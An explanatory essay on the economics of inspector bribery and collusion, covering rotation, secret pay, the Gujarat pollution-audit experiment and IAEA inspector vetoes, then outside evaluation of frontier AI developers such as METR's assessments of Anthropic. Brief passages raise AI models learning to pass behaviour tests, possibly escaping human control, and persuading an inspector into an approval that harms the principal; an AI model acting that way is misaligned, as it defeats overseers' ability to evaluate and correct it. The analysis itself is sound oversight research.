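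The more it costs to keep an experienced inspector honest, the more expertise an owner can accept losing. In the earlier example of a productive plant, an inspector who found proof 60 percent of the time but needed a reward of 80 for reporting it left the owner with an expected cost of 88. If a newcomer finds proof only 30 percent of the time but cannot be bribed, the owner pays no reward and loses the rent of 100 in the other 70 percent of cases, so the expected cost is 70. The experienced inspector would be better only if the newcomer's success rate fell below 12 percent.

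This comparison makes rotation look better than it often is. It leaves out training and assumes that rotation stops every bribe, whereas in Abbink's experiment a third of the corrupt decisions remained. It also assumes that the principal loses only money when an inspector misses something. If the newcomer misses a crack in a pressure vessel, the loss may be far greater than any rent.

### Inspectors with secret pay

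The manager in the last section secretly gave two people the same question to make them work harder. Ortner and Chassang use secrecy to make bribes fail. A firm can usually work out how much an inspector would want for staying silent, because inspectors in the same job earn similar pay and face a similar risk of dismissal. If the inspectors' employer secretly varies how much each of them has to lose, the firm can't tell how much to offer.

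Suppose a firm could gain 50 by dumping waste illegally, and prosecution would cost it 100. The ministry discovers one false report in ten and dismisses the inspector responsible. An inspector who earns 500 more than in the next best job loses 50 on average by hiding the crime, so they will want a bribe of at least 50, which is the firm's whole gain. If the inspector earned only 300 more, a bribe of 30 would be enough, and the firm would profit from the crime.

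The ministry can get the same protection for half the money if it secretly pays the extra 500 to only half its inspectors. The firm could offer a token bribe, but half the inspectors would refuse and report it, which would cost the firm 50 on average. It could instead offer 50 to be sure of success, but neither option leaves it with a profit.

Ortner and Chassang find that the cheapest scheme uses many levels of pay. In this example, half of the inspectors receive nothing extra and the rest receive different amounts up to 500. The average is about 153, so the scheme costs less than a third as much as paying everyone 500.

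| Bribe offered | Inspectors who accept | Average spending on bribes | Average cost of prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 67% | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 40 | 83% | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The ministry varies inspectors' pay so that the share who would accept a bribe b is (100 − 50) / (100 − b). More inspectors would accept a larger bribe, but the extra cost to the firm exactly offsets its gain from the higher chance of acceptance. If the ministry instead paid every inspector the average of 153, the firm could bribe any of them with little more than 15.

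New York police did something similar in Operation Ampscam, posing as electrical inspectors and arresting contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who knew about such officers could offer a bribe that only ordinary inspectors would accept, and risk arrest, or offer enough to tempt an undercover officer too. Ortner and Chassang think the arrests are consistent with contractors making low offers, though the operation was not designed to test their model.

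Secret differences in pay can backfire if inspectors already differ in their scruples. Suppose one in five would take a bribe without qualms, while the other four would want an additional 60. If all of them receive an extra 200, a firm needs a bribe of 80 to be sure of success, so it only commits crimes that gain it more than 80. Now suppose half of each group receives an extra 400 and the other half receives nothing extra. A bribe of 60 will win over everyone without scruples and the half of the others who get no extra pay, or 60 percent of inspectors. If a refusal costs the firm 100, its expected cost is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76, so crimes that gain it between 76 and 80 become profitable.

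Ortner and Chassang show more generally that random pay helps when strong scruples are rarer than weak ones, and does harm when they are more common. A ministry is unlikely to know which is true of its inspectors, but if their pay already varies a little, it can find out from their reports. Suppose most inspectors receive an extra 200, and a few receive 0 or 400. If these groups report crimes on 6, 2 and 16 percent of visits respectively, an even mix of the two extremes would report 9 percent, as long as firms behaved as before. Because 9 percent is more than 6, a small step towards more varied pay should reduce crime. The ministry should not judge a large reform just by comparing total reports before and after it, because reports can fall either when there is less crime or when more inspectors accept bribes.

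Inspectors could undermine secret differences in pay by showing firms their payslips. Firms could not rely much on an inspector's word alone, because an inspector with little to lose would also claim to have a lot to lose in order to get a larger bribe. Ortner and Chassang suggest that varying how closely the ministry checks each inspector's reports may be better than varying pay. Firms cannot easily verify how often the ministry does this, and honest inspectors lose nothing from the checks. Unequal pay for the same work might seem unfair, and inspectors who resent it could become more willing to take bribes.

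### A go-between who collects the secrets

In *Turning Bribes into Lemons*, Stapenhurst and Clausen (2026) point out that Ortner and Chassang's method can fail when inspection is imperfect. If an inspector sometimes finds evidence against a firm that has tried to comply, the firm will want to offer at least a small bribe, and some inspectors will accept it. Stapenhurst and Clausen therefore propose keeping both the inspector and the firm uncertain.

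In one example, a developer would earn £10 million from a hotel, and an auditor finds evidence that the hotel would harm local wildlife. The regulator could prevent a bribe by paying the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence. Under a cheaper scheme, the regulator secretly gives the auditor and the developer each a random number between 0 and 1. If the auditor hands over the evidence, the person whose number is at least twice the other's wins £10.1 million. Half the time nobody wins, so the average cost is £5.05 million.

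The two could instead hide the evidence and share the £10 million. But a person with the number 1 has an even chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth £5.05 million on average, so this person will refuse an equal split of £5 million, as will anyone with a number above about 0.99. A person who is willing to split therefore probably has a lower number and is easier to beat for the prize. Knowing this, the people with the highest remaining numbers refuse too, and so on until nobody will agree. The same thing can happen in used-car markets, where buyers suspect that any car on offer is a bad one, or a "lemon".

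A criminal organisation that can enforce deals could still make the bribe work. It pays the auditor and the developer £1 million each in advance and asks for their numbers. If either number would win the prize, it tells the auditor to hand over the evidence. If neither would, it has the auditor destroy the evidence and takes the £10 million from the hotel. The auditor and the developer have no reason to lie about their numbers, because they get no more money if the evidence is destroyed, or if it is handed over when neither number wins. The organisation makes an average profit of £3 million, and the hotel goes ahead in half of the cases in which it should not.

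Stapenhurst and Clausen defeat this go-between with a third random number, which stays secret until the end and sets how far ahead the winner must be. Almost any number now has some chance of winning, so both people would exaggerate theirs to persuade the go-between to allow the contest. The average cost is still £5.05 million. They prove that no scheme can do noticeably better against every possible form of bargaining. They also prove that the cost falls further if more people must agree to hide the evidence. With five people instead of two, it would be a fifth of the stake.

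Because the developer can also win the prize, it has less reason to protect wildlife. Suppose protection costs the developer £2 million and reduces the chance of damaging evidence from 35 to 10 percent. The developer will pay for protection only if its average prize after such evidence is no more than £2.1 million, but under equal odds it is £2.525 million. The regulator can solve this by giving the auditor better odds, at a total cost of about £5.09 million.

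The regulator must also make sure that both people look at their numbers, cannot prove them to each other, and keep any prize they win. If they could promise not to look, neither would know enough to refuse a fair split. These conditions may be harder to meet than the calculations suggest, because a prize of several million pounds gives both people good reason to seek ways around them.

### When nobody can check the report

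The auditor in this example has evidence that the regulator can verify. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* quotes Tirole's argument that soft information, which cannot be verified, becomes useless if the inspector and the inspected party collude. This is true in the simplest case, in which the two can transfer money without loss and have the same information. Like the production engineer and the worker in Tirole's example, they will choose whichever report brings them the most money in total. The principal can make them indifferent only by treating the inspected party the same way after either report, so there is no point in asking for one.

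Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that an inspector's unsupported opinion can be useful if the firm still knows something the inspector does not. In the earlier example, the firm's unit cost is either 6 or 10. The inspector and the firm both see signs that the cost is probably low or probably high, but only the firm knows the actual figure. When a firm says its cost is high, the principal wants to order 50 units if the signs point to a low cost and 80 if they point to a high one. A low-cost firm earns an information rent of 4 for each unit the principal would order from a high-cost firm, so it earns 200 in the first case and 320 in the second. It would therefore pay up to 120 for a report that its cost was probably high.

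The principal can prevent this by paying the inspector 120 when the inspector reports "probably low" and the firm then admits to a low cost. If such reports are right 60 percent of the time, the principal can recover the money on average by charging the inspector 180 when the firm turns out to have a high cost, since 0.6 × 120 = 0.4 × 180.

The charge gives the inspector a reason to change the report when the firm's cost is high. An inspector who knew the cost would do this every time and save 180. But an inspector who doesn't know it must offer a deal that covers both possibilities. If the deal secures an order of 80 units for a high-cost firm, a low-cost firm can pose as one and will demand a rent of 320 instead of 200 to tell the inspector the truth. On average the deal saves the inspector 0.4 × 180 = 72 and costs 0.6 × 120 = 72, so the inspector gains nothing from it.

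In this example the principal pays nothing for the inspector's opinion, because the inspector cares only about average income. A risk-averse inspector would want extra pay to accept a gamble between gaining 120 and losing 180. The principal would then shrink the gamble by bringing the two orders closer together, perhaps to 55 and 75 units. If the inspector is extremely risk-averse, the orders become almost equal and the opinion becomes almost worthless.

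A better-informed inspector is not always more useful to the principal. An inspector who can only guess at the firm's cost gives the principal no information, but one who can always tell the exact cost can collude with the firm perfectly. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that the best inspector for the principal has a level of accuracy between these extremes. This gives some support to rotation, since an inspector who has spent years at the same firm may know it too well.

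Cont is less optimistic. In his model, soft information is worthless if bribes lose no value in transfer, even though the inspector doesn't know the firm's type for certain. It keeps some value if bribes do lose value in transfer and the inspector's observations are reliable enough. One important difference is that Cont's principal can never charge the inspector, so it could not impose the 180.

### Leaving the firm to the inspector

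In a model by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, a principal who worries about collusion can do as well by contracting only with the inspector as by dealing directly with both the inspector and the firm. The inspector then hires the firm and decides what to pay it.

A principal in direct contact with the firm can raise what the firm would get if it refused to collude. However, a firm with a better alternative keeps more of its rent in any deal with the inspector. The inspector then has less reason to distort the deal to reduce that rent, so the two can collude more efficiently. The principal therefore wants to keep the firm's alternative as poor as possible. Delegation has the same effect, because a firm that turns down the inspector gets nothing.

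Delegation does not eliminate the cost of collusion. It only matches the best that this principal could do by contracting with both while they were free to collude. The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The inspector has some bargaining power over the firm and does not know its exact cost when offering it a contract.
- The firm has only two possible costs, and the inspector can receive only two possible signals.
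- The principal can commit itself not to communicate with the firm.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Celik in which the inspector's information is structured differently. The inspector learns which group of possible costs includes the firm's actual cost, and the principal can do strictly better by dealing with both parties.

von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018), in *Sweet Lemons*, give another reason to keep direct contact. They show that a principal can recover soft information even from two parties who know exactly the same facts, if it creates a new secret between them. Suppose the owner of a contaminated site would gain 10 from a report that it was clean. The principal asks both the owner and the inspector for a report and imposes a heavy penalty if they disagree. It also tosses a coin to choose between two payment schedules and tells only the inspector which one applies.

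| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Both report contamination | Owner receives 11, inspector pays 5.5 | Owner pays 11, inspector receives 5.5 |
| Both report a clean site | Owner pays 11, inspector receives 5.5 | Owner receives 11, inspector pays 5.5 |
| Owner's gain from the lie, including the 10 | −12 | 32 |
| Inspector's gain from the lie | 11 | −11 |

An inspector who knows that schedule B applies will not lie for less than 11. At any lower price, only an inspector under schedule A will agree, and the owner will lose 12. That inspector could offer the owner up to 11 for the lie, but this would not cover the loss. A bribe of more than 11 would persuade the inspector under either schedule, but the lie is worth only 10 to the owner on average. So no bribe is acceptable to both, and honest reports cost the principal nothing on average.

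The owner and inspector could still defeat the scheme if they could wait until the principal had paid them and then share the money. Together they would receive nothing on average by telling the truth and 10 by lying, so they would agree to lie. Von Negenborn and Pollrich assume that the two must settle any bribe before they report, and that it cannot depend on what the principal later pays them. They consider this realistic when the reward is part of a general salary or a later promotion, because it is then hard to tell how much of it came from one report.

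Stapenhurst and Clausen object that the method prevents corruption at almost no cost only if rewards and punishments can be unlimited. They calculate that in their hotel example, a version with limited payments would cost three quarters of the stake, while their own scheme would cost half.

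## What if the inspected party chooses and pays the inspector?

Rotation and secret pay both work by disrupting deals between the inspector and the inspected party. But if the inspected party hires its own inspector, as the plants in Gujarat did, the inspector may be lenient even without a deal, to avoid losing a client.

### How a fee can do the work of a bribe

Suppose a plant pays an auditor 30 for an annual audit that costs the auditor 20. The plant replaces the auditor after a bad report but keeps it for another four years on average after a clean one, so a clean report brings the auditor 40 in future profit. The regulator discovers one false report in twenty and withdraws the auditor's licence, which is worth 500, so the auditor can expect to lose 25 by filing a false report. The auditor therefore gains 15 by lying, even though the plant has offered nothing beyond its usual audit fees.

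The condition is the same as for an inspector with a well-paid job, except that the auditor gains by keeping business instead of taking a bribe. A false report pays when V > p × L, where V is the future profit the auditor would lose by reporting honestly, and p and L are again the chance of discovery and the loss that follows. V can be much larger than the profit from one client, because other clients may also leave an auditor known to be strict. If two other plants would leave, V is 120, and the regulator would have to discover 24 percent of false reports to make them unprofitable.

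The fee is legal, so none of its value is lost in hiding it. Neither side has to trust the other, because rehiring a lenient auditor is already in the plant's interest. Rotating auditors does little good if the plant picks the replacement, who will want the same reputation for leniency. Competition among auditors makes matters worse, since an auditor who has already decided what to write can skip the measurements and charge less than 20.

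Letting the inspected party choose its inspector can bias reports even if nobody lies. Suppose five honest experts would put the chance of a serious accident at a plant at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 percent. If the expert were picked at random, the reported figure would average 10 percent. A plant that knows the experts' earlier work can hire the one with the lowest estimate and publish a figure of 4 percent.

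Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees in advance. This made it harder for a company to withhold payment over a rating it disliked, but the company could still choose a different agency next time.

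Some clients do want a strict auditor, because they need outsiders to believe the report. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but the effect was evidently too weak to keep auditors honest.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996, with rules meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Each audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But the plant still chose the auditor and paid the fee.

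Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so auditors had little reason to fear discovery.

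In 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of the 473 plants that needed these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
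- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this type themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

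Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, so the two systems can be compared directly. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
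| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, but auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors took part. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's reports under each system and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system.

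About six months after the last audit, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, as was a 2.7 percentage point increase in the share of readings within the limit.

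The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator warned a plant of closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. The average reduction depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants outside the reform. Capping the highest readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought the readings were genuine because those plants had been breaking the rules for some time.

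The experiment cannot show which of the four parts worked, because there were too few plants to test each part separately and every plant in the reform received all four. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus added to the effect of the other parts. But the bonus began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients.

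Duflo and colleagues doubt that every part would work on its own. Without checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or return some of it to the plant. If plants can still choose their auditors, the expected penalty from checks has to outweigh what an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. A lottery is not enough if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring. In the earlier example, the lottery and the central fund would reduce V from 40 to zero, so the expected loss of 25 would keep the auditor honest unless the plant offered a direct bribe.

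The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and may have produced benefits of $7,300, although Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. The reform ran for only two years, and they warn that its effect might fade if, for example, the colleges that repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

### When a state can reject its inspectors

Arms inspection gives the inspected party less control over who inspects it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, the director general proposes an inspector and gives the state their name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts. It can also object later, and the agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals hamper inspections, the director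 general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors. States that have accepted an additional protocol have three months to reject an inspector, and are considered to have accepted anyone they do not reject in that time.

A state can therefore veto inspectors but cannot pick them, and the agency pays their salaries. An inspector whom one state rejects can work on other countries for the same pay, so V is small. The veto can still change who inspects. If a state rejected the two strictest of the five experts in the earlier example, the average estimate would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent among the remaining three, unless equally strict experts replaced the two.

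A veto can also remove expertise. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the decision removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted this.

### Who evaluates AI developers?

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems have even more control than the plants in Gujarat, because they can also decide what the inspector sees and publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. When an assessment involves non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing and scope, and whether the results are published.

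The law has done little to change this. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models' risks, but does not require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions, for example if a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

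The article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls on Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory. A mandate would stop companies from avoiding evaluation altogether, but it would not by itself make the evaluators independent. Audits in Gujarat had been mandatory for more than a decade when the experiment began.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has assessed several companies, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

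METR does not need Anthropic's money. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that the organisation had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for its latest assessment of the company. Anthropic did supply free tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data. The fee in V > p × L is therefore zero, but an evaluator that depends on access can lose that access instead. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

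### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

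Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

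These rights limit how much a company can mislead the public by choosing what to remove. Suppose an evaluator finds six alarming pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company removes five of the alarming ones. Readers who saw only the remaining evidence would conclude there was little to worry about. They would have fair warning if they also saw the evaluator's conclusion and learned that it rests on hidden evidence.

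However, the reader cannot check that warning. METR may have seen hard information, but once Anthropic has removed the evidence, the public receives METR's judgement, which is soft information. In Tirole's model the danger is that the inspector hides evidence from the principal, whereas here the company hid it with the inspector's knowledge, under terms both had accepted.

An earlier report by Anthropic shows how much can depend on access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator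 implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate on the company's central estimate, but would have been just as accurate if that estimate had been 1.2.

The company can also limit what the evaluator examines. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of the METR team, who declined. METR disclosed the offer and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the same conflict of interest. Such job offers are a familiar revolving-door risk, and disclosure at least lets readers take the possible bias into account.

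### Why developers keep control

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR quotes a third reason for the November redactions, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it also concerns safety, because if faster progress is dangerous, a report warning of it could add to the danger by publishing the methods behind it.

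Critics object more to the company's control over secrecy than to secrecy itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not really independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is weak on authority, because a bank cannot end its supervision when it chooses.

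METR's published work offers some evidence against the view that it has become lenient. In May 2026, METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey the company relied on. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR deeper access later that year. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

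An auditor in Gujarat who wrote such reports would have expected to lose the client. Anthropic may have kept METR because it wants governments and customers to believe the results, and they would be less likely to believe a lenient evaluator. That reason could disappear if a finding were damaging enough to threaten a product or a stock-market listing. The evidence also comes from an evaluator that a company invited back, so it doesn't cover evaluators that companies never invited.

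Companies do not always remove so much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The November assessment dealt directly with how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what a competitor would most like to know.

When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could compare them. It still said that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

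### Could the Gujarat reform work for AI?

Brundage and colleagues propose several changes that would make an evaluator's future depend less on a developer's approval. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

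They would also create a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, which a 2002 law set up after a series of accounting scandals. The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research. These organisations would gain from a larger market for audits, but they would also have to accept more supervision.

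A central fund would be fairly easy to copy, for example with a levy on developers. A lottery would be harder because few organisations have the necessary skills, and a newcomer would need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to get to know a client's books. Evaluators chosen by lottery would also need a right of access, or a company could show an unwelcome evaluator very little.

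Repeating an AI evaluator's work would be harder still. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and the regulator could base pay on the difference between the two readings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If two evaluators disagreed, nobody would know which one to pay more. Cotra therefore worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature, and wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

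Publishing the evidence would conflict with the developers' reasons for secrecy, but a company can keep its methods from competitors and still show them to others. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator with the full version could send a second team to check the evaluator's reasoning and could judge whether each redaction protected a real secret or hid an embarrassing result.

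Even full access would not guarantee that the company had been honest. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

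## Can argument alone win over an inspector?

An inspector who takes no money from a company and can see all its records still has to hear the company explain them, and a good explanation may be enough to win a favourable report. Suppose a plant manager wants an inspector to approve a boiler. If the manager hands over every test result, the inspector learns what the principal would want them to know. If the manager hands over only the tests the boiler passed, the inspector may draw the wrong conclusion from true facts. If the manager presents a 300-page calculation, the inspector may approve the boiler without understanding the calculation. The manager never pays the inspector or lies, so penalties for bribery and false statements don't help.

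### When the company designs the test

A company that chooses the test can sway even an inspector who sees every result and knows the company's aim. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, and who must tell the judge everything they reveal. The same numerical example applies equally well to an inspector.

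Suppose 30 of a company's 100 plants comply with the rules, and nobody yet knows which. The inspector approves any plant that is at least 50 percent likely to comply. The company's best choice is a test that every compliant plant passes, along with three in seven of the others.

| | Compliant plants approved | Non-compliant plants approved | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
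| The company's test | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Of the 60 plants that pass the company's test, 30 comply. A plant that passes is therefore 50 percent likely to comply, which is just enough for the inspector to approve it. The company wins 60 approvals even though only 30 of its plants comply. If the plants that passed were any more likely to comply, the company could win more approvals by making the test slightly easier.

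The inspector makes 70 right decisions with or without the test. A rational inspector who knows how a test works can always ignore it, so on average its results cannot do any harm. But the inspector gains nothing from this test either, because the company designed it to keep the whole benefit.

A principal with a stricter standard than the inspector's can be much worse off with the company's test. Suppose the government considers approving a bad plant four times as harmful as rejecting a good one, so it wants a plant to be at least 80 percent likely to comply before the inspector approves it. An inspector who rejects every plant turns away 30 good ones, which does 30 units of harm if each wrongly rejected plant counts as one unit. With the company's test, the inspector approves 30 bad plants, which does 4 × 30 = 120 units of harm.

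The government can limit this loss by setting a higher standard for the inspector to apply. If μ is the share of plants that comply and t is the minimum probability of compliance that the inspector requires for approval, the company can win approval for at most μ / t of its plants. When 30 percent of plants comply, raising t from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces this maximum from 60 to 37.5 percent, because the company has to offer a more demanding test. The government could also choose the test itself. An AI developer that sets the scope of an outside evaluation has some of the same power as the company.

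Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the company cannot hide or alter its test results. If it could, a rational inspector would give those results less weight, and a trusting inspector could end up worse off than with no test.

Persuasion does not require false beliefs. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that a very capable AI could be superhumanly persuasive just by finding actions that benefit both itself and its listener and presenting true evidence of the benefit. This is reassuring when people decide for themselves, but an inspector decides on behalf of a principal. A quick approval might save both the AI and the inspector a month of work but harm the principal.

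### A new story about old facts

A persuader may offer no new evidence, only an explanation of facts the listener already knows. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who believes that all five had the same chance of success, and who knows nothing else, would give the sixth a 57 percent chance of succeeding. The entrepreneur says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count. On that view, the chance is 80 percent.

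Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that the investor accepts whichever explanation makes the known facts more likely. This run of failures and successes had an 8.3 percent chance under the entrepreneur's story and a 1.7 percent chance under the ordinary explanation, so the investor believes the entrepreneur, even though nothing had changed in this example. A plant that failed two inspections and then passed three could tell the same story about its new safety manager.

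The investor's mistake is to forget that the entrepreneur chose the story after seeing the results. Suppose the investor had initially put the chance of such a change at one in ten, equally likely at each of the four points between start-ups. If the investor then weighed all the possibilities by how well they fit the record, the forecast would rise from 57 percent to only about 61 percent.

An explanation can leave listeners worse off on average than if they had heard nothing, unlike the test results in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. More data does not necessarily protect them, since a longer record has more points at which something might have changed. Persuaders can sway listeners most when results depend heavily on luck, because the true explanation then fits the record poorly. They also do better if they can tell each listener a different story in private, which is a reason to make companies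 argue their case on the public record.

However, a story that fits the facts well also makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give the listener little reason to change their mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could convince people that a basketball player is the next LeBron James by pointing to one successful free throw, because ordinary players make them all the time.

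### Arguments the inspector cannot follow

Bank regulators used to set fixed capital ratios, the minimum amount of its own money a bank must have for a given amount of lending. From 1996 they increasingly let banks calculate their requirements with their own risk models. By the financial crisis, some banks' capital had fallen as low as 2 percent of their assets. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) suggests that some regulators did not understand the banks' arguments and were unwilling to admit it.

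In the model, half of all banks are good and half are bad. A regulator wants to impose tighter rules on a bank unless the bank is at least 60 percent likely to be good. Each bank can search for an argument against tighter rules, but searching takes effort. Four in five of the arguments a good bank finds are in its favour, compared with one in five for a bad bank, so a favourable argument is some evidence that the bank is good. Half of the regulators can follow any argument, while the others can follow only the simpler ones. A bank can present a complicated argument that counts against it, hoping the regulator won't notice.

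A regulator who can't follow a bank's argument against tighter rules accepts it, because future pay depends on seeming able. Imposing the rules without refuting the argument would reveal the regulator's ignorance, since an abler colleague would have either accepted the argument or refuted it. Letting the bank off is safer for the regulator's reputation. The mistake may come to light only if the bank gets into trouble, and that sometimes happens even when an able regulator has let a bank off.

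The table shows the results for the numbers in Hakenes and Schnabel's main example.

| Regulator | Good banks that avoid tighter rules | Bad banks that avoid them | Share of these banks that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every argument | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Cannot follow some, and says so | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| Cannot follow some, and hides it | Almost 100% | 95% | 51% |

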